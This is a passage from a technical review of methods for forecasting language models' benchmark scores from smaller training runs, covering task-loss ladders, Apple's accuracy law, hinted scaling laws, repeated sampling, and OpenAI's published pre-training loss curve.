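| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
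| ARC, easier questions | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Four of the eight forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores for both models, which is impressive for a ladder whose largest run used about an eightieth of the 7B model's compute. The two ARC forecasts were too inaccurate to be of much use.

### How an error in the loss reaches the accuracy

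The easier ARC questions show what went wrong. The fitted formulas for that test are

L = 0.56 + 79,412/N^0.66 + 3,958/D^0.42

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.65 / (1 + exp(−4.13(L − 0.74)))

For a model with 6.89 billion weights trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, the first formula predicts a task loss of 0.606, which the second converts to an accuracy of 76%. The model actually scored about 85%. The predicted loss was 13% higher than the true loss of about 0.535, but even with the true loss, the second formula gives only 80%. Each formula therefore caused roughly half of the underestimate.

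The two errors can also cancel. On SIQA, the predicted loss was 4.3% too high and the sigmoid's error was 4.7% with the true loss, yet the full forecast was only 2.0% off. The effect was larger on WinoGrande, one of the excluded tests, where the sigmoid's error was 23.7% with the true loss but 8.9% with the predicted loss. A good two-step forecast on one model can therefore be partly luck, so each step is worth checking separately.

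The steeper the second curve, the more an error in the predicted loss grows when it is converted to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account by measuring the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. This loss predicted accuracy somewhat better when they used its true value, but its values lie very close together. On PIQA, 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the 13B model, an error of 0.6% in this loss led to an error of 2.9% in accuracy, and on ARC-Challenge an error of 4.7% led to one of 19.5%. On MMLU, the forecasts missed by 9 and 10 points instead of less than 1.

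A third choice was ordinary loss on held-out web text from C4. It did worse than task loss on MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and SIQA, but it cut the ARC errors to between 1 and 2.5 points. Its average error for the 7B model over all eight tests was about 2 points, compared with 3.8 for task loss. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss, because loss on general web text may predict scores poorly on tests from other domains, and because they trust the results on the two largest tests most.

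When the ladder used 0.1% of the 7B model's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally improved predictions more than training the small ones for longer. The same ladder, which used 0.45% of OLMo 2 32B's compute, also predicted that model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA to within 3 points.

The ladder could not forecast scores in the letter format. The 7B model's letter scores jumped after around 70,000 steps and the 13B model's after around 20,000. By the 6 × N × D rule, the models had used 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs by then, several times what any ladder model used. Each model's scores jumped at the same point on every test, which is further evidence that the models were learning the answer format. To forecast the final letter score on MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues needed checkpoints from the first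 half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run.

### Apple's formula

Krajewski and colleagues hold the ratio of training tokens to weights at 20, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. For such models, they propose

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute in FLOPs, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Every tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by the same amount, 10^α. Accuracy itself follows an S-shape: it starts near zero, rises faster for a while, and then levels off towards 100%.

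If Q is the probability that the model writes the correct answer to a single question, then −ln Q is the model's total loss on that answer, which makes it less surprising that −ln Q behaves like a loss. But a benchmark averages over many questions of different difficulty. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fit, and they offer no theory of why the average should follow the same curve.

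A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test scores well above zero, so the formula needs a correction for chance level:

Q′ = (Q − Q_chance) / (1 − Q_chance)

Q′ then replaces Q. To estimate chance level, Apple averaged the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOPs. This gave 53% on PIQA, slightly above the theoretical 50%. A PIQA score of 80% therefore becomes (0.80 − 0.53)/0.47, or 0.57.

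### Two points and three curves

Suppose a model trained with 10^21 FLOPs scores 50% on a test where random guessing scores 0%, and one trained with 10^22 scores 60%. The values of −ln Q are 0.693 and 0.511, so ten times the compute multiplied −ln Q by 0.737. Multiplying by 0.737 again gives 0.376 at 10^23 FLOPs, so the law predicts a score of exp(−0.376), or about 69%. The fitted α is 0.13.

A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute gives almost the same answer. If it runs from 0% to 100%, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 at the first point and 1.5 to 1 at the second. The next factor of ten raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, which is an accuracy of 69.2%. A sigmoid that levels off at 75%, perhaps because the test contains many faulty questions, can also pass through the same two points.

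| Curve through 50% and 60% | 10^23 FLOPs | 10^24 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's law | 68.6% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| Sigmoid from 0% to 100% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| Sigmoid from 0% to 75% | 66.7% | 70.6% | 72.7% |

Two points aren't enough to choose between these curves. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it passes exactly through both points and there are no errors to compare. A third model at 10^23 would hardly help separate the first two curves, since they differ there by 0.6 points, less than the standard error of most benchmarks. Noise in the original scores matters more. If the second model had scored 61%, Apple's law would predict 70.3% at 10^23. A developer needs many models over a wide range of compute to choose a curve, and even then may be unable to choose the ceiling until a model gets close to it.

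### The held-out runs

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models. The largest had 17.6 billion weights and was trained on 357 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web text from the DCLM collection, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, using only scores at least 5 points above chance, and then used it to predict the scores of larger runs, up to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOPs.

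They compared the law with a "broken" scaling law, a more flexible curve that has six fitted numbers and can change slope once. The table shows the average errors on the held-out runs. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. WebQS is a trivia test, and LBPP is a programming test.

| Benchmark | Apple's law, points | Apple's law, relative | Broken law, points |
|---|---|---|---|
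| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 7.3% | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| ARC, easier questions | 1.9 | 2.4% | 5.6 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.7% | 2.5 |

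Each formula did better on six of the twelve tests, so the case for the simpler one is that its average error was slightly lower and its results varied less when Krajewski and colleagues changed the cut-off for the fitted runs. The error on GSM8K is large enough to matter to a developer choosing between two recipes.

Part of the error on the easier tests comes from assuming that a perfect score is possible. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated the maximum score from the data instead, the error fell from 3.0 to 0.8 points on HellaSwag and from 1.5 to 0.2 on PIQA. But the same method gave a maximum of 51% for WebQS, which they consider unlikely to be right. The method works only where some of the models used for the fit already score close to the maximum.

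Krajewski and colleagues also fitted two-step forecasts to their own runs. The published averages match five multiple-choice tests: the two parts of ARC, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The direct law missed by an average of 1.5 points on these tests. The two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step and 4.7 with a sigmoid. They attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second, as happened in Ai2's forecasts for the ARC questions.

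Ai2 had reached the opposite conclusion. When Bhagia and colleagues combined their two steps into a single formula, the average error rose above 30 points, and for CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size. They fitted the formula's seven adjustable numbers to only 16 finished models, whereas Apple fitted two numbers to dozens of models with a fixed ratio of tokens to weights. The contrast is stronger evidence about the need for enough data per fitted number than about whether a forecast should pass through the loss.

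Apple's task was also easier than Ai2's. Its largest target used about six times as much compute as the largest fitted run, whereas Ai2's targets used about 80 and 200 times as much as the largest ladder model. Going by Apple's list of runs, the fitted models together took about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly as much as the largest model they were used to predict. A developer would want a forecast that takes far less compute. The law often stayed accurate with a lower cut-off, which reduces the compute needed, but we can't infer the error over a factor of 200 from a 2-point error over a factor of six.

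### Other ratios of tokens to weights

Many developers train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to use. Compute alone can't describe them, so Krajewski and colleagues extend the law to

−ln Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

This formula is the scaling law for loss without the constant E, because Apple's researchers assume that an unlimited model would answer every question correctly. For the easier ARC questions, their fitted values are A = 1,533, a = 0.375, B = 2,923 and b = 0.381, with a chance level of 29%. With 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, a developer could train a model with 7.1 billion weights on 141 billion tokens, or one with 2.5 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. The formula gives an accuracy of 73% for the larger model and 69% for the smaller one.

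Apple tested the formula by holding out every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run with 160 tokens per weight, the highest of its five ratios. The average error was 1.8 points, or 6.4% relative error. OLMo 2 7B was trained on over 570 tokens per weight, so predicting the scores of a model like that would mean using the formula well beyond its tested range.

### The case against

The strongest objection to these results is that researchers who report smooth laws may have chosen tests and settings where such laws happen to hold. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that average performance scales reliably. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were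 too noisy to tell. The problem is not limited to obscure tests, since the tasks included standard ones such as BoolQ.

Even a smooth relationship between loss and accuracy can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two open text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better at a given loss when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on code. A developer who used only one of these validation sets would have drawn a confident conclusion about the training data that the other set contradicts.

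A law found in one laboratory may also fail to hold in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' study and DataDecide, with loss measured on C4 in both cases. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, which used more answer options. BoolQ scores showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' study but none in DataDecide, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores improved in both studies, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise were very different.

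The effect of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues described, is one reason to expect such failures. They found that correlations weakened from log probability to accuracy on other benchmarks as well as ARC-Challenge. The measures kept the same order in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations. They suggest also predicting the wrong options' probabilities, but when Ai2 used a loss that included these, small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in predicted accuracy.

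### What a controlled setting solves

Apple's design avoids several of these problems. The direct law doesn't use a validation loss, so the choice of validation text can't reverse its conclusions. All the models in a fit share the same data mix, recipe and scoring method, which removes the differences that changed the trends between Gadre and colleagues' study and DataDecide. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes.

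The wrong options are also less of an obstacle under these conditions. If the recipe is fixed, their probabilities change with compute too, and a curve fitted to accuracy captures the combined effect of changes in the right and wrong options. The curve can predict average accuracy without being right about any single question, because shifts on different questions partly cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the correlation with compute question by question, so their results and Apple's smooth averages can both be correct.

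To check that the law was not specific to one data mix, Krajewski and colleagues trained another set of models on C4 alone. Scores on eight of the twelve tests rose more than 10 points above chance, and the law fitted them well. On mathematics and code, the models stayed at chance because C4 contains little of either. These results support using the same form of curve for different mixes, but the fitted numbers are specific to each mix, so a developer must train a new set of small models for every candidate. Even then, as DataDecide showed, using the fitted curves to choose between corpora may work no better than ranking the corpora by their models' scores at one small size.

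The controlled setting doesn't resolve the objection about the choice of tests. Apple reports twelve tests, which don't include BoolQ, SIQA or MMLU, and a good average on these twelve doesn't show how many of Lourie and colleagues' 46 tasks would become predictable under the same conditions. Some of the failures Lourie and colleagues counted probably come from small, noisy tests or mixed recipes, and would disappear. The law would still fail on a task where larger models truly do worse, because its formula only allows accuracy to rise. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better methods may overcome it.

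Developers also can't use the law to tell in advance whether a new test will follow it. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and that fits made below that amount can be fragile. They report average errors but no range for an individual forecast. They tested only one kind of architecture and only ordinary pre-training. If the data changed in mid-training, as it did for OLMo 2, a forecast of mathematics scores from the first stage would be badly wrong.

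### Forecasting the rest of a run

Lourie, Hu and Cho later worked on a method that doesn't assume a particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network called NeuNeu to predict the rest of a score trajectory from its first 20%. Its inputs are the scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 pieces of held-out text. Averaging these probabilities into a single loss would discard information, because two models can have the same average loss but assign low probabilities to different words.

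They trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion weights and 24 corpora. They then tested it on runs with a new seed and on runs that used C4 (a corpus left out of its training). They also tested it on two kinds of model that were not in its training data: the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion weights, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines the usual attention layers with recurrent ones, an older design that processes text in order.

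Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which use a sigmoid to map loss to accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the model's true future loss, so none of their error came from predicting loss. The table shows average errors in points on seven tests, including the errors of a baseline that always predicts the test's average score from the training runs.

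| Benchmark | Average score | Logistic law | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| SIQA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| ARC, easier questions | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

NeuNeu gained most on HellaSwag, whose curve is steady, and hardly anything on WinoGrande. BoolQ remained almost unpredictable. A small error on SIQA is only weak evidence of a good method, because scores vary so little across these runs that even the average is a fair forecast.

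Most of the advantage comes from seeing the start of the run. A version of NeuNeu that received the earlier scores but no loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic laws. Those laws used one curve per test for every run, whatever the training data, and their errors on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid were about four times as large as on a new seed. Lourie and colleagues had pointed out this weakness, that the same loss can go with different scores when the training data differ. The first fifth of a trajectory already shows some of that difference.

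NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. These ranges should contain 80% of the true scores, and they contained 77.6%. In predicting which of two partly trained models would finish with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic laws 63.7%. On 13 tests that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, NeuNeu had lower errors than logistic laws fitted to those same tests.

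A forecast from the first fifth of a run covers a factor of five in compute, about as far as Apple's. The developer has to start the large run to get this forecast, so NeuNeu is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to begin one. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on tasks where the model chooses among given answers, and they expect that tasks where the model writes its own answer may behave differently.

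## The Delphi models: forecasting a score that small models cannot reach

Apple fitted its law only to scores at least 5 points above chance. A developer's small models may not score that well on a hard test, as happened on GSM8K with the Delphi models, an open scaling ladder. Every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs solves between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, while the largest, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, solves 25.9%. The smaller models' scores show no trend that a fitted curve could extend.

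In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave the small models help with each problem, which produced a trend in their scores. They fitted a formula to these results and used it to predict the largest model's score without help. When fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, the formula gave a prediction within 3 points of the true score. An ordinary accuracy law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

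### The ladder

The Delphi models come from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. A single recipe sets each model's size and training settings from its compute budget, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the models. The training text is a mix of web pages, code and mathematics. The learning rate falls to zero over the last fifth of every run, so the scores don't have the mid-run shortfall that Qi and colleagues measured. The largest model has 25 billion weights and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*.

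Marin registered a forecast of that model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result. Benchmark scores were harder to forecast because accuracy stays near chance in models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOPs. Marin therefore forecast them in two steps, as Ai2 did, but fitted the second step to stronger models from other developers.

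The original ladder had ten compute budgets, most of them with a single seed. Van Adrichem and colleagues extended it to twelve budgets, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, with models of 447 million to 25 billion weights and three seeds at every budget except the largest.

### Three kinds of help

The hint level, H, measures how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 50. The worked solution is "The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. Then 72 − 50 = 22 are left."

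Truncation puts the first part of the solution in the prompt. At H = 0.5, this is roughly the first sentence, and the model has to finish the calculation. Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of its words, half of them at H = 0.5.

Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Logit mixing adds the teacher's scores to the small model's:

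mixed score = small model's score + H × teacher's score

Suppose the small model gives the correct token "72" a score of 0 and the wrong token "62" a score of 1, while the teacher gives them 3 and 0. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "72" is 27% at H = 0, 62% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. For Delphi, the teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the worked solution in its prompt.

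Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the Delphi models on 256 GSM8K problems, sampling each problem at least 32 times per seed. Accuracy rose smoothly as the models received more hints, climbing steadily with masking but changing little with truncation until most of the solution was visible. When masking hid half of the words, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every hint level.

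More help also acted much like more compute. On a chart of compute against hint level, the points of equal accuracy formed roughly straight, parallel lines, so a given amount of help replaced about the same multiple of compute whatever the model's size.

### From hinted scores to a forecast

The formula is a sigmoid in both compute and help, with a floor:

accuracy = max(F, bottom + (top − bottom) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

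Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The other six numbers come from the fit:

- F is the floor, the score of models too weak to solve the problems. Accuracy stays at F until the sigmoid rises above it.
- "Bottom" and "top" are the levels between which the sigmoid runs. With logit mixing, the top depends mainly on how good the teacher is.
- b₁ is the effect of ten times more compute, and b₂ is the effect of one more unit of help. Their ratio, b₂/b₁, is the exchange rate between help and compute.
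- b₃ moves the whole curve towards larger or smaller models.

The following invented scores show how the forecast works. The floor is 2%, the bottom is 0% and the top is 100%.

| Compute | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 2% | 2% | 27% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 2% | 5% | 73% |

The sum inside the sigmoid is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is −1 for a score of 27%, 1 for 73% and −3 for 5%. At H = 1, ten times more compute raises it from −1 to 1, so b₁ is 2. For the larger model, half a unit of help raises it from −3 to 1, so b₂ is 8.

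Without any help, the larger model's log odds fall from 1 to −7, which is an accuracy of 0.1%, too low to detect above the floor. A model trained with 10^23 FLOPs has three more factors of ten in compute, which adds 6 to the log odds and brings them to −1. The forecast accuracy is therefore 27%, even though neither small model scored above the floor without help.

The forecast is sensitive to the slopes. If the larger model's log odds without help were still −7, changing b₁ from 2 to 1.8 would make the forecast 17%, and changing it to 2.2 would make it 40%. Van Adrichem and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting all six numbers at once to every small model at every hint level (11 levels for masking and truncation, 29 for logit mixing).

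### How well it worked on Delphi

The forecast within 3 points used logit mixing. Van Adrichem and colleagues made nine such forecasts of the largest model's score, each from a different number of small models. The average error was 3.3 points. The worst forecast was off by 6.6 points and was fitted to models with at most 0.03% of the largest model's compute.

The ordinary law was a sigmoid fitted to the scores alone. Its prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOPs, and it was too high when the fit included only the three smallest models. Many different sigmoids pass close to a series of scores near zero, so a little noise determines which one fits best.

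The two-step method did no better. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to the small Delphi models, the method predicted an accuracy of almost zero for the largest one. They then added eleven stronger models from other developers to the second step, as Marin had done. This gave a good curve from bits per byte to accuracy, but the largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of it. The second step therefore magnified errors from the first, as in Ai2's forecasts for the ARC questions. A developer training a model stronger than any public one would also have no stronger outside models to add.

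Masking and truncation were less reliable than logit mixing. When the forecast spanned more than a tenfold increase in compute, masking predicted scores well below the true score and truncation predicted scores well above it. The average of the two forecasts did well partly because their errors cancelled, which may not happen on another ladder.

Without the extra seeds at each budget, the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. To get the lower error, a developer must therefore train each small model several times with different seeds, though these runs take little compute compared with training the target model.

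All these forecasts were also made after the largest Delphi model existed, unlike Marin's forecast of its loss. Knowing the model's score could have influenced the choice of formula, teacher and hint levels. There is only one model at 10^23 FLOPs, with one seed, so the test consists of nine attempts to predict a single number.

### Released models on AIME and HLE

Van Adrichem and colleagues also report that hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and four families of released, post-trained models. These four families are Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and Google's Gemma 3, each with five or six sizes. Their forecasts used masking and truncation, with the number of weights in place of compute.

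The tests were harder than GSM8K. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the 60 problems come from its 2025 and 2026 exams. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. The most extreme result was for Qwen2.5 on AIME. From the two smallest models, the ordinary law predicted that the 32B model would score close to 100%, but it scored about 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

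The main comparison left out pairs of model family and test in which every model scored zero without hints, which is reasonable because predicting another zero is trivial. It also left out pairs in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary law should do best. The 21-point error therefore shows how badly ordinary laws can fail when small models score near zero, and it doesn't conflict with Apple's 2-point average error on easier tests.

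These families are also weaker evidence about pre-training than Delphi, because post-training affects their scores and only Delphi was designed as a ladder with one data recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues name the shortage of open ladders as their main limitation, because they can't tell whether an error comes from the method or from differences in how a family's models were trained.

### When help carries information

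Making a test easier is not enough. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a control in which the model gets credit for the right answer with probability H and otherwise answers as usual. If a is its score without help, its new score is

H + (1 − H) × a

Two models that both score zero without help will both score 50% at H = 0.5, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. The easier test therefore adds no information about which model is better. To add any, a hint would have to help the stronger model more.

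Masking on GSM8K may partly have this weakness. Van Adrichem and colleagues removed the final answer line from each solution, but they blanked out the answer in the working only for truncation. In the example about the baker, "22" would remain visible unless it happened to be masked. Some of the rise with masking could therefore come from copying the answer.

Logit mixing can even help a weaker model more than a stronger one. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than large ones at intermediate hint levels. The small models' own token scores were closer together, so the teacher's scores outweighed them more easily. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely corrected the ranking and reduced the forecast error for the 32B model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. However, van Adrichem and colleagues chose this correction after seeing the problem. They did not see it on Delphi.

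Every method also needs a worked solution or a stronger teacher. GSM8K comes with solutions. For AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues generated them with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they kept only the HLE questions for which they could get a correct solution. This and other filters left 176 of the 2,500 HLE questions. They probably removed many of the hardest questions, on which a developer would most want to forecast performance.

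### Fine-tuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, had earlier tried to predict when scores would start to rise by giving weak models practice instead of hints. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA-3B on different amounts of data from each test. With more practice, scores started rising at a higher pre-training loss, that is, in weaker models. They modelled this with two formulas:

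score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

E = E₀ + k × (log D)^a

L is the pre-training loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and D is the number of practice examples. B is the score before the rise, and A sets how steep the rise is. After fitting the formulas, Snell and colleagues reduced D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which is only a handful. The resulting E is their forecast of the loss at which scores will start to rise without fine-tuning.

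They checked the forecasts against 7B and 13B models on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. When they left out the later checkpoints, they could predict the rise on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute, but the other two tests required models with about half.

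An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. On APPS, a difficult programming test, even the 70B Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start rising at a loss about 0.15 lower. They estimated that reaching it would take a model of 325 billion weights, nearly five times as large, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No such model exists to test the prediction.

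The method also predicts only where the rise starts, not how high the score will be at a given scale. It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may help the model learn the ability faster.

### Many attempts at each question

A third approach keeps the test unchanged and measures very small success rates directly. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each problem until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 5,000.

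They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights and used the others to forecast the largest model's score on HumanEval, the programming test. Success rates followed nearly the same law that Apple later proposed, with model size in place of compute. Fitting a separate curve to each problem gave a forecast of 5.987%, against a true score of 5.990%. That precision was partly luck, since the forecast for a second series of models was 4.40%, against a true score of 4.28%. The largest model used in the fit had 1.5 billion weights, so the forecast extrapolated by a factor of only about 2.6 in compute.

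| Method | What varies | What it forecasts | Furthest forecast described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Amount of practice data | Loss at which scores start to rise | About 4 times the compute |
| Repeated sampling | Number of attempts | Score | About 2.6 times the compute |
| Hints | Amount of help | Score | Over 1,000 times the compute |

Repeated sampling doesn't need worked solutions, but it can take a lot of compute, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 100,000 attempts on average to solve a problem once. A related measure, Pass@k, takes a similar amount of compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that its standard estimator needs at least k attempts on every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried Pass@k as a kind of hint, counting each doubling of k as one unit of help. It generally did better than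 the ordinary law but worse than the average of masking and truncation. Neither Pass@k nor repeated sampling suits multiple choice.

### Emergence and dangerous abilities

Delphi models that all scored near zero on GSM8K already differed in how much they gained from hints, and those differences predicted the later rise in scores fairly well. This supports the view that the models improved gradually rather than suddenly, and that all-or-nothing scoring hid their progress, although solving a problem with hints is a different task from solving it alone.

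Other abilities may not be as predictable. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the law predicts, and the growth sped up in larger models. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely for the researchers to measure the whole curve.

Hu and colleagues also proved that if each step of a task follows the law, the need for several steps can't cause this acceleration, because the hardest step eventually slows progress. They suggest that larger models may switch to a better internal method of solving the task. Their only evidence is that a formula that assumes two methods fits the curves well. If they are right, forecasts from small models that still use the old method would be too low, with or without hints.

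This kind of error matters most for safety teams, who want to know before a training run whether the model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Snell and colleagues argue that policymakers also need time to prepare for such abilities. An ordinary law that predicts 13% when the true score is 26% could give both groups too little warning.

Hints could also make these tests cheaper. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, which is too expensive to repeat thousands of times. In a separate experiment, they ranked seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME. They found that one attempt per problem with part of the solution shown gave about as accurate a ranking as five attempts without help.

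For a cyberattack, a hint could be the first part of a successful attack, which the model would then have to finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried this. The hint would have to come from an attack that had already succeeded, so this method could not be used to warn of an attack that no person or model has yet managed.

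## OpenAI and Anthropic: what falling loss says about frontier models

Apple and Marin kept to one recipe when they compared models, and under those conditions, models with equal loss usually get equal scores. The leading developers change the recipe with every new model. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the loss of their successive base models, which are the models at the end of pre-training. OpenAI's loss barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, although its products improved a great deal over that period. The loss then fell quickly in 2026.

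### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program can use a model's predictions to compress text. It can store a token the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce a smaller file.

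Pachocki therefore proposes loss as a common measure for developers. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's post. The other two convert the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens, and into bits per token.

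| Model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

These small differences add up over a passage. The fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the third row makes a 100-token piece of code about 3.3 million times more probable. These figures can't be compared with LLaMA's losses or the threshold of 2.2 that Zhipu AI found, because the text and the tokenizers differ.

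Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with how capable the models seem in use, but would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute. They are plotted against dates, so they show how fast OpenAI's models improved but not how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

### A break in February 2026

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In this fit, which leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10.

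OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months at the faster rate, and in around three years at the slower rate.

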